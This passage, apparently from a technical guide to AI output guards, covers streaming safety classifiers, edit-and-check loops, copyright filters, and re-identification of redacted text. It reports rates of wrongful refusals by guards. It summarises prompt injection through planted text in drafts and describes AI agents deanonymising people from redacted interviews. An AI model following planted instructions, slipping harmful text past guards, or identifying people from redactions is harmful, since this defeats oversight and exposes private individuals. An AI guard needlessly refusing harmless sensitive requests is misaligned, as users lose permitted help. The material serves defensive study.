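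*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead of rewinding by doing it only when a guard flags the text. The system hides the newest 40 tokens from the user and checks the whole text after every 20 new tokens, so each token goes through two checks before the user sees it. If the guard flags the text, the software deletes the 40 hidden tokens and returns the main model to its state before it wrote them. The model then generates a replacement, with up to five attempts.

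Regenerating a response under the same conditions often produces the same kind of text. Hu and colleagues therefore prompt the main model to write a short criticism of its answer, beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". They put this criticism at the start of the new text, and the model continues from there.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails prompts. Without intervention, 12.28% of the responses were harmful. Quality in the table is the win rate against GPT-4o's answers. The wait includes the first 40 tokens.

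| What happens after a rewind | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate again, nothing added | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66 tokens |
| Add only the fixed opening words | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54 tokens |
| Add a note without the fixed opening | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58 tokens |
| Add a note with the fixed opening | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57 tokens |

A few fixed words of apology achieved about 70% of the improvement over plain regeneration. At the speed in the earlier example, the full method's average wait is 4.3 seconds, including three seconds for the initial window.

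The note fills the start of the text that the software releases, so a user reading an ordinary answer could suddenly come across an apology for something they never saw. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the process as invisible to the user. A shop would probably want to remove the note before delivery, but Hu and colleagues don't test whether the continuation would still make sense without it.

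The experiment also supports editing only where there is a problem. Hu and colleagues tried *contrastive decoding*, which pushes the main model away from the words an uncensored copy of it would choose. When they applied it at full strength to every token, 6.55% of responses were harmful and quality fell to 0.01, compared with 4.57% and 49.63 when they applied it only after a rewind.

A longer window helped more than extra attempts. The harmful share levelled off at about 4.5% with more attempts but fell to about 1% with longer windows, where the average wait was 120 tokens, or nine seconds in the example. A longer rewind probably goes back to a point before the answer started to become harmful, whereas five new attempts from just after that point may all become harmful too.

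These harm rates are biased in the method's favor, because the classifier that scored the final responses was also the guard that triggered the rewinds. The software retried until that classifier passed the response or the attempts ran out, so the score mainly measures how often the attempts ran out. When they do, generation continues, and the user may receive the harmful text. Hu and colleagues suggest a refusal as a safer default.

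In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of CARE, using their own guard and two other models as judges. On prompts designed to get past safety training, one judge rated 47.5% of Qwen3-4B's responses safe without CARE and 85.7% with it. The other judge's figures were 64.7% and 95.7%. The average wait was 70 tokens. Rewinding made responses safer, but by the stricter judge's count about one in seven was still unsafe. Results were worse when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, with 72.0% safe and an average wait of 101 tokens.

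### Checking every token

Running an ordinary guard on a stream takes a lot of compute because the guard rereads the text from the start at each check. If it checks a 667-token answer (about 500 words) after every 32 tokens, it processes about 7,400 tokens in total. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard keeps its earlier results and processes each token once, so it processes only 667 tokens. It labels each new token safe, unsafe or controversial.

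To train it, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each unsafe response became unsafe. They cut the responses off at each token and had several models write continuations. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations made the response unsafe or controversial. But a model may add unsafe text to a harmless opening, so another model judged the opening alone. The first token that failed both tests marked the start of the hazard, and every later token received the unsafe label too. These labels suit a guard that stops the response, but they are less useful for redaction because they don't show where the hazard ends.

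Zhao and colleagues compared the guard's first alarm with human labels on 813 responses. In almost 86% of them, the alarm came in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. In the rest, it came too early, too late or not at all. If the alarm is slightly late, a window can make up for the delay, but a guard that masks only from the alarm onwards would leave the start of the unsafe text in place.

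Checking every token also gives the guard many chances to be wrong. In its tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a whole answer as unsafe if there is one alarm anywhere in it, as is usual for streaming guards. Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 667 tokens is then 1 − 0.9999⁶⁶⁷, or about 6.5%. Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by raising an alarm only after two flagged tokens in a row. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a phrase that misleads the guard at one token will often mislead it at the next.

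The streaming version scored about two points lower on F1 overall than the version that reads finished responses. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the streaming version seeing only part of the text.

### When the meaning depends on what follows

That average gap is small, but the problem is larger for sensitive topics. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen et al., 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops an answer at the word "overdose", although the answer is about preventing one. A guard can also miss a harmful answer that begins with harmless words, because the answer's purpose may become clear only when its parts are read together.

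FreoStream adds a second check to a streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, another version of the same small model predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the answer as a whole, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. Wang and colleagues also retrained the streaming guard to recognise disguised attacks better.

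The table compares FreoStream with two versions of Qwen3Guard, all built on models with 0.6 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures show the share of harmless but sensitive requests that were refused. The last two show the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Guard | Wrongful refusals, GPT-4o | Wrongful refusals, DeepSeek-R1 | Attacks, GPT-4o | Attacks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
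| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 28.37% | 19.38% | 17.18% | 8.60% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished answer | 17.09% | 15.68% | 30.27% | 16.32% |
| FreoStream | 7.20% | 9.37% | 12.51% | 6.35% |

Reading the finished answer led to fewer wrongful refusals but let more attacks through. FreoStream did best on both measures. The second check accounts for almost all of the drop in wrongful refusals. Without it, the wrongful refusal rate with GPT-4o was 28.71%.

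The second check can only cancel alarms. If a sentence looks harmless until a later one makes it dangerous, it raises no alarm to start the check, and the user has already read it by the time the guard flags the text. The main model also keeps generating text while the second check runs, so a chat system would have to hold that text back or risk showing it.

Wang and colleagues use the verdict only to stop or continue, but it would be just as useful for deciding whether to rewind. A window handles short-range ambiguity more simply, because the guard can read the next 30 words instead of predicting them, but it doesn't help if the explanation comes three paragraphs later.

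### Stopping at the first bad word

Many streaming guards don't edit at all. They end the answer when they find a problem, which is simple and fast. In the shop's example, the customer would receive this:

"Our courier left your order with another customer on your street by mistake. Their number is"

Because the guard stops the response, the customer misses the most useful part of the answer, which is that a free replacement will arrive on Thursday. The response still reveals some of the hazardous information, that the other customer lives on their street, because that sentence passed the guard before the number appeared.

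The heater answer would be worse. If the guard flags it only at "overnight", the customer has already read "Yes. Wrap the crack in tape, run the heater on low", with no warning after it. One of Zhao and colleagues' labelled examples, a response about carbon monoxide, has the same structure. Its first sentence lists sources of the gas, the annotators' unsafe labels begin at the second, and the fourth and last gives advice on ventilation and maintenance. A guard that stops the response at the second sentence leaves the list on the screen and drops the safety advice.

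A short window would let the shop remove the unfinished sentence and add a note that the answer is incomplete. For the phone number, the shop could do better by masking the digits and letting the main model continue, so that the customer also receives the sentence about the replacement.

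## Checking the edited response before it is released

An edit can fail to fix the response. The shop's guard might mask one copy of a phone number and miss another, or rewrite the advice about the cracked heater cable but still leave the customer running the heater overnight. A checker reviews the edited response before the customer sees it. If the edit failed, the software can try again or give up.

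### The edit-and-check loop

A simple version of the loop looks like this:

```
notes = check(draft)
if notes is empty: deliver draft and stop

repeat up to 3 times:
    edited = edit(draft, notes)
    faults = check(edited, draft)
    if faults is empty: deliver edited and stop
    add faults to notes

block the response
```

The last line makes the loop safe to run. Hu and colleagues' rewinding system has no such step, so harmful text can reach the user after five failed attempts. *POaaS* (2026) describes a service that edits users' prompts and returns the original prompt if every edit fails. Returning the original is sensible for a prompt, but a response guard that did the same would deliver the hazardous draft.

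The checker can also break down. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter for prompts to coding assistants that "fails closed", meaning it blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable verdict or can't be reached. A leak is irreversible, while a needless block only inconveniences the developer.

Each attempt in the loop starts from the draft, because repeated rewriting can distort a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Depending on the model and task, 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. For example, one X-ray report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature, and the paraphrase gave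 it as the cause. When a Claude 4.5 model paraphrased the medical sentences repeatedly, the share with increased certainty rose from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that errors in facts and meaning also build up over chains of translations.

When the third attempt starts afresh, it may bring back a fault that the second had fixed, so the loop keeps all the earlier notes.

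### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it tests | An edit that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Nothing in the text still breaks the policy | One copy of the phone number remains |
| Preserved meaning | The permitted content is still there, with the same certainty | "Should arrive on Thursday" becomes "will arrive on Thursday" |
| No new claims | Every statement comes from the draft or an approved source | "The courier has apologised" appears from nowhere |
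| Valid format | People and software can read the result | The reply begins "Here is the rewritten answer" |

The policy check requires only the customer's question and the edited text. To check whether the edit changed the meaning or added claims, the software also needs the draft. It can split both texts into single claims, as FactCorrector does with drafts, and compare the two sets. A permitted claim that appears only in the draft was lost in editing, and any claim that appears only in the edited text was added.

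A strict ban on additions would reject a good answer about the heater, because "unplug it" isn't in the draft. The shop could allow additions that its policy or the product manual supports.

Certainty is harder to test. Belem and colleagues had a language model choose the more certain of two texts, then repeated the question with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The model's judgements matched the consensus of human annotators more closely than the average annotator's did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). But people agree so weakly about certainty that this check will still make many mistakes.

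Format checks are mostly ordinary programming. *POaaS* strips openings such as "Here is the rewrite" and rejects edits more than twice as long as the original. *CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a tool that cleans code before a model reads it. The tool parses the code again after each edit and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. The shop would need a similar test if its model returned structured data, because deleting one quotation mark can make a record unreadable.

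### BloomScrub, a check with a guarantee

For some policies, the compliance check can be exact. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a rewriting guard against long word-for-word quotations from copyrighted works. For example, if the shop sold novels and a customer asked how one begins, the main model might recite an opening page it had memorised in training.

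BloomScrub alternates between running a detector that looks for quotations and having a language model rewrite the response to remove them. It allows at most five rewrites. If a quotation over the length limit still remains, the system withholds the answer.

The detector is a *Bloom filter*, a compact record of a set of strings. It starts as a long row of zeros. To store a string, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and writes a 1 at each of those positions. To look up a string, the software checks the same positions. If any of them holds a 0, nobody ever stored that string. If they all hold a 1, the string is probably in the set, although other strings may have put those 1s there. With *n* strings, *m* positions and *k* hash functions, the chance of a false match is about

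(1 − *e*^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

Ten positions per string and seven hash functions give a chance of about 0.8%.

A Bloom filter can therefore raise a false alarm, but it never misses a stored string. BloomScrub's filter stores strings of 25 characters. If it holds every 25-character string in a novel, a 60-character quotation from that novel produces 36 consecutive matches (60 − 25 + 1), so the software can calculate the quotation's length from the number of matches.

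After rewriting alone, 10.9% and 5.6% of the answers in two of Zhang and colleagues' tests still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters, or about nine words. Withholding answers at the end of the loop brought both figures down to 0.0%. The guarantee comes from this final block, and a better rewriter only reduces how often the system needs it.

The guarantee is only that no delivered answer contains a quotation above the length limit from a work in the filter, where a quotation is an unbroken run of matching characters. It doesn't cover works missing from the filter. Changing one character in every 25 prevents a match, as does close paraphrase, though a court might still find that the paraphrase infringes copyright. The detector also performs only the first of the four checks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the rewrite adds a new preamble and invented facts, which a search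 for quotations can't detect.

### Why edited text is hard to judge

A lookup cannot determine whether advice is still dangerous, because an edited answer usually keeps the topic and vocabulary of the unsafe draft. For example, a good rewrite of the heater answer might read, "Don't wrap the crack in tape or run the heater overnight, even on low," which uses almost the same words as the bad advice. The checker therefore has to assess whether the edited answer would still help someone do harm.

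Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the user's prompt and estimates, at each token of the response, the probability that the response has become unsafe. They designed it for streaming, but an operator could also run it on a finished edit.

Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of their guard on 478,532 responses. Only 2.2% of the unsafe ones had any safe text before the harm began, so the guard could do well in training by classifying responses from the prompt alone. To check for this, they tested it on 332 matched pairs. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

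| Which response the first version flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

The guard never got a pair of responses the wrong way round, which suggests that it wasn't judging the responses themselves, since a guard that did would sometimes make that mistake. On the unsafe responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm. In an edit-and-check loop, a checker like this would often reject a perfect edit for the same reason it rejected the draft, and the loop would end in a block.

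To reduce false alarms, Lenin and colleagues showed the guard more safe examples by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe.

They then built a second training set of 106,043 responses, in which each safe response is paired with an unsafe one. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt at a similar length and in similar words, and differ only in whether they give practical help with the harm. To train the guard not to treat a reassuring opening as a sign that the rest is safe, 51.2% of the unsafe responses deliberately open with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. An earlier version of the guard had missed harmful answers that began with a sentence of refusal, and a rewriter that adds a warning but keeps the instructions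 produces similar text.

The two texts in a matched pair also have to come from the same language model. In an early attempt they came from different models, and accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88% while the average F1 on public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles. Similarly, if an operator trains a checker on unsafe drafts from the main model and safe rewrites from the editor, the checker might learn to approve any text that resembles the editor's writing.

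The released guard averages the weights of the first version and a copy trained further on the twins. Its F1 across six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, but it still misses 19.5% of unsafe responses and flags 14.3% of safe ones. Averaging can also make the guard worse at catching harm that begins partway through a response, which matters for edited text. In an earlier round of training, the copy trained on twins caught 72.6% of these responses, and the averaged model only 47.6%. Lenin and colleagues chose averaging because it gave better overall scores, but the unaveraged copy might be better for checking edits.

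Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judge models from different families agreed closely on which answers were needlessly cautious but differed substantially on which were harmful. Many edited answers are partial refusals, which are especially hard to classify.

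### Extra attempts give a weak checker more chances to fail

BloomScrub can safely try five times because its filter never misses a stored string. But with a classifier that misses a fifth of unsafe responses, every new attempt is another chance for an unsafe edit to get through.

Suppose the editor produces a safe version with probability *g* on each attempt, and the checker has HaloGuard 2.0's overall error rates. Each attempt then delivers a safe response with probability 0.857*g* and an unsafe one with probability 0.195(1 − *g*). Otherwise the loop continues. The table shows how the loop ends for invented values of *g*, assuming attempts are independent.

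| Draft | Attempts allowed | Safe answer delivered | Unsafe answer delivered | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to fix (*g* = 0.6) | 1 | 51% | 8% | 41% |
| | 3 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| | 5 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| Hard to fix (*g* = 0.1) | 1 | 9% | 18% | 74% |
| | 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| | 5 | 26% | 52% | 22% |

Allowing three attempts instead of one adds 30 percentage points of safe answers and about four of unsafe ones for the easy draft, but 11 points of safe answers and 23 of unsafe ones for the hard draft. A shop should therefore allow several attempts to fix a clumsy reply about a delivery, but perhaps only one to fix a dangerous answer.

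Real attempts aren't independent. If the editor keeps making the same mistake and the checker keeps catching it, fewer unsafe answers get out than the table suggests. But the notes can also make things worse, because if they name the words the checker flagged, the editor may replace those words and leave the hazard in place.

### When the editor and checker make the same mistakes

The share of hazardous drafts that still reach the user as hazards after one edit is the editor's failure rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on those failures. If the editor fails on 10% of hazardous drafts and the checker misses 20% of hazards, whether or not the editor missed them too, 2% get through. If the checker instead misses 60% of the hazards the editor missed, 6% get through, even if both models' average error rates are unchanged.

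Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. These were exam questions, so the size of the effect may differ for hazards.

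Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well general language models and specialised decision models grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. The experiment couldn't separate the possible causes, which include shared training data and disagreement among the human graders.

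A checker might also go easy on text from its own family. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three models score the psychological safety of chatbot replies. Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies 3.16. GPT-5 and Claude were slightly harsher on their own replies, by about 0.12 points.
- Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, analysed 7,489 verdicts on child safety. After allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, the odds that a judge would flag a response from its own family were about 30% lower. If a judge would normally flag 30% of such responses, it would flag about 23% of its own family's.
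- *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign of favouritism when Gemini rechecked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on AI counsellors. The two judges agreed on 60% of the turns by a GPT counsellor and 62% of those by a Gemini one.

The last result is hardly reassuring, because two judges that agree only 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question can't both be reliable. The choice of judge can matter more than a judge's bias toward models from its own family. In *aipsy-judge*, Claude flagged 15.3% of the relevant replies for unsafe advice and Gemini flagged 1.5%.

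Using a checker from a different model family than the editor is an easy precaution, but an operator shouldn't multiply their average error rates as if their errors were independent. The operator can instead collect cases where the editor left a hazard in, have people confirm them, and measure how many the checker misses.

### Instructions inside the draft

A rewriter receives its instructions and the draft as one stream of text. If the main model has quoted a web page or an email, the draft may contain a sentence that reads like an instruction, and the rewriter may follow it. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), three undefended models followed instructions planted in the text they were processing 70% to 94% of the time. Cleaning the text first lowered that rate but did not eliminate the problem.

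The boundary can also fail without an attack. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 texts to edit, each followed by a casual remark from the user, such as "I barely slept last night". The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. A blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any of them. Markers around the text to be edited helped 19 of the 20, and adding an instruction to leave out everything outside the markers helped further.

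| Model | No markers | Markers | Markers and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 41.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |

In an edit-and-check loop, the draft sits beside other text, including the checker's notes. If no markers separate the draft from this text, a customer might receive an answer that mentions the fault the edit was supposed to fix.

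Markers are also text, so a model can misread them. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and normally a token gets the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to the material to process. ASIDE groups the numbers for the material into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). After further training, the model can distinguish instructions from material starting at its first layer.

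Scores on a test of this separation rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. In one set of attacks through planted text, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, but in another it fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. The method requires software to identify the two kinds of text in advance. An editing guard can always do this because it receives the draft separately from the policy. The operator also needs access to the model's weights.

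An editor that returns only a list of spans to mask is less exposed to planted instructions than a rewriter, because an instruction can change what the editor masks but can't add words to the answer. The checker reads the same planted text, so it needs the same markers as the rewriter.

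## Whether redacted personal or confidential facts can still be inferred

Long before language models existed, statistics offices had to deal with redactions that let readers infer the hidden facts. Suppose an office publishes the yearly turnover of businesses in two districts. One district, North, has only one brewery, so publishing a figure for breweries there would reveal that firm's turnover. The office therefore hides the figure.

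| | Bakeries | Garages | Breweries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 25 | hidden | 83 |
| South | 30 | 35 | 22 | 87 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | 40 | 170 |

Anyone can recover the hidden figure by subtraction, since 83 − 40 − 25 = 18. Hiding the figure for North's garages as well doesn't help, because readers can recover it from the garage column (60 − 35 = 25). The office has to hide the figures for garages and breweries in both districts, which statisticians call *complementary suppression*. A reader can then work out only that the brewery's turnover is between 0 and 40. Statisticians also check that the remaining range is wide enough, because it can be narrow if the other hidden figures are small.

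Context in ordinary text can reveal removed information, as totals can in a table. In an *inference attack*, someone works out what was removed from the remaining text and outside knowledge. Suppose a reader sees the invented sentence "She moved to [CITY] to work on the overnight ferries, and she takes the tram past the cathedral," and starts with 1,000 equally likely cities.

| Clue | Cities left | Information given away so far |
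|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| Overnight ferries | 100 | 3.3 bits |
| A tram line | 16 | 6.0 bits |
| A cathedral | 4 | 8.0 bits |

A guard can mask a city's name completely and still leave clues in the sentence that narrow the candidates from 1,000 cities to four. The reader's chance of guessing the city then rises from one in 1,000 to one in four. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so picking one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and picking one out of four takes 2, which means the clues reveal about 8 of the 10 bits. To protect the city, the guard would have to hide some of the clues too.

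The online shop has this problem when its guard masks the other customer's phone number but leaves the words "on your street". If the town has 40,000 households and the street has 40, those words reveal about 10 of the 15 bits needed to identify the household. The customer could get the rest by asking six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the house number is above 20. A guard that looks for names and numbers would not mask the answers.

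### What a model can guess after masking

Language models have the general knowledge needed to infer personal facts that a text doesn't state. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of a Reddit comment whose writer had walked over to see the "left shark" live. The comment doesn't name a place, so a redaction guard has no place name to mask. But the left shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so a model can infer that the writer lived there.

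Span recall, the share of sensitive spans a guard finds, can mislead. In another example, a writer mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If a guard masks only one of these facts, it has found half of the sensitive spans, but a reader can still learn the writer's age from the other.

Staab and colleagues tested masking on 426 real Reddit profiles that people had labelled with attributes such as age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked them. Masking therefore prevented fewer than a quarter of the correct guesses.

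In *adversarial anonymisation*, one model tries to guess personal attributes from a text, and a second model uses those guesses to remove or generalise the words that gave them away. This repeats on each new version until the first model can't guess anything or the process reaches a limit. With GPT-4 in both roles, guessing accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the guesses, the rewriter did worse after five rounds than it did with them after two.

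Specific facts were the easiest to protect. After Azure's masking, GPT-4 still correctly guessed 24.6% of the cities and 59.2% of the countries. Three rounds of adversarial anonymisation cut the rate to 1.3% for cities, but only to 46.1% for countries.

The remaining 41.6% overstates the leak, because a model can guess some attributes without any real evidence. Someone who hadn't read the comments would get the writer's sex right about half the time. In one case, the rewriter had removed every mention that the writer was a woman, but the text was still about lipstick, and the model guessed correctly from the topic.

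Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. A shop could afford that for sensitive replies, but the customer would have to wait for several extra model calls. Passing the test shows only that one particular model couldn't guess the facts. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) also scores redaction by what a reader can still infer. By that measure, masking with GPT-5 removed only 39% of the sensitive facts.

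### What remains in a record without its identifiers

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much more an attacker who already knows something about a person could learn from a collection of sanitised records. They split each original record into single claims and gave the attacker three of them, chosen at random and reworded. A search program then picked the sanitised record that best matched those claims, and a language model judged how much of the original record's information that record still contained.

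The table shows the results for patient descriptions taken from medical exam questions. The information column is 100% minus the paper's privacy score.

| Treatment | Attacker found the right record | Information still available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% |
| Azure masking | 79% | 74% |
| GPT-4o sanitises and paraphrases | 70% | 67% |
| Model replaces self-disclosures with vaguer wording | 55% | 45% |
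| Adversarial anonymisation, three rounds | 54% | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that 74% of the information survives Azure's masking. But even unmasked records score only 85%, partly because the search sometimes picks the wrong record, so masking lowered the score by 11 percentage points.

Azure removed direct identifiers well. What survived was mostly symptoms, social history and test results, which the service isn't designed to remove and which a medical researcher would want to keep, so the 74% isn't a count of failed redactions. The figure in the other column is more worrying, because it shows that an attacker with three ordinary facts could pick out the right masked record about four times in five and then read everything else in it. A single reply to a customer gives an attacker much less to search, but a shop that keeps a log of redacted conversations has created a collection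 that can be searched in the same way.

The US health privacy rules, which list 18 categories of identifiers to remove from medical records, have the same gap. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that in children's cancer care, a named hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a patient even after every listed identifier is gone.

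### From redacted text to a name

With web search, a model can identify a person as well as guess their attributes. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They wrote a short description of each user from their posts, removed names, handles and personal links, and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

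These users had put their real identities on their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. They judged that the agent identified nine of the scientists, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided the verification problem by generating 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew each person's identity in advance. The best models correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews against 12 attackers. The table gives the attackers' average success rate.

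| Defence | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and other listed types | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks, then a model paraphrases | 45.9% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks the spans to mask | 35.1% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34.2% |

At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after Presidio masked them. Wen and Li had chosen interviews that at least one attacker could solve, so these aren't rates for ordinary text. Still, Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the clues were mostly in plain phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. The model trained on earlier attacks masked 2.64% of the characters and protected people much better. False details also protected people fairly well, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, assumed they were transcription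 errors and still named the right person.

Cutting off web search is only a partial defence, because three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people in the full set from memory alone. Redaction also protects less as models improve, and a company can't take back redacted text it has already published. After Presidio's masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 26.6% of the people in the sample, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 79.0% at its highest reasoning setting.

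Wen and Li also told the attackers not to identify anyone, and some of the answers look just like a redaction guard's output. One model wrote that it was withholding the person's name, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, with two named institutions and an unusual type of lectureship, which anyone could paste into a search engine. Of the answers that withheld a name, 58% still contained a substantial description of the person. A guard that masks the name in an answer like this but leaves the description does very little to hide who the person is.

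### Looking for the clues in each text

The standard attributes don't cover identifying details such as a rare lectureship or an unusual project. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces AURA, a system that first uses a web-search model to look for anything in the text that could identify the speaker. AURA then runs the adversarial anonymisation loop to locate the risky spans and masks them. Another model writes several sets of replacements for those spans only, and AURA keeps the version that leaks least.

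Li and colleagues tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a search agent had already linked to particular people. The ranges cover three attacker models and, for AURA, three versions of the system. "Useful information" means facts about a speaker's background paired with what they said, a combination a researcher might want to study.

| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Useful information kept |
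|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA did better than adversarial anonymisation in both columns. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the eight standard attributes, attackers identified between 3 and 14 speakers, so much of the gain came from searching each text for clues specific to it.

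A longer prompt may not solve this problem. The detailed instructions told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, and the attackers identified about twice as many people as with the brief instructions. The model probably preserved identifying clues along with the content.

*Differential privacy* is the only method in the table with a mathematical guarantee. Here it adds controlled randomness to the choice of each word, which limits how much the output can reveal about the original. At the strictest setting, attackers identified no one, but the output kept none of the useful information. Looser settings kept up to 59.3% of that information but let attackers identify some speakers. AURA has no such guarantee, so a better attacker could find clues that it missed.

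### What the placeholders give away

The type named in a placeholder can also give away sensitive information. For example, "We left [NAME]'s [PRESCRIPTION] with you by mistake" reveals that a neighbour takes medication. A general label such as [REMOVED] would hide this.

Placeholders can also show how many people a text mentions. AWS describes tags such as [NAME-1] and [EMAIL-1]. If a guard gives each person a different number, a manager with a team of four who reads "[NAME-1], [NAME-2] and [NAME-3] complained about their manager" can infer that three of the four complained.

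Some guards reveal the length of what they removed. The sample output in Microsoft's *Azure Language Text PII redaction* has eight asterisks in place of "John Doe" and twelve in place of a phone number. AWS's redaction settings offer either one symbol per hidden character or a label for the type. In the ferry example, suppose the four remaining cities are Oslo, Tallinn, Helsinki and Gothenburg. Eight asterisks would leave only Helsinki, revealing the last two bits.

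A redaction leaks more when it is exactly as wide as the text it hides, as a black bar in a PDF often is, because letters differ in width. Microsoft Word also shifts visible letters slightly depending on the hidden ones. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, calculated that a typical PDF made with Word leaks about 13 bits about a blacked-out surname, enough to pick one person out of about 8,000. A chatbot can avoid this leak entirely by replacing the text with a fixed-length label.

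Consistent pseudonyms link everything a text says about one person, and those facts can together identify them. Suppose a shop's logs cover a million customers, and one of them, renamed "Clara Voss", appears in three conversations. She says in one that she works nights, in another that she has twins, and in the third that she keeps bees. If each fact fits one customer in 100 and the facts are independent, each conversation alone leaves 10,000 candidates, but all three together leave one (1,000,000 ÷ 100³).

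The shop could use a new pseudonym in every conversation, but then it could no longer follow one customer's complaint through its logs. Someone might still be able to link the conversations. In one test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, treated the parts as separate users, and had language models match them. In the best result across this and two similar tests, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches.

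### Exact copies and near copies

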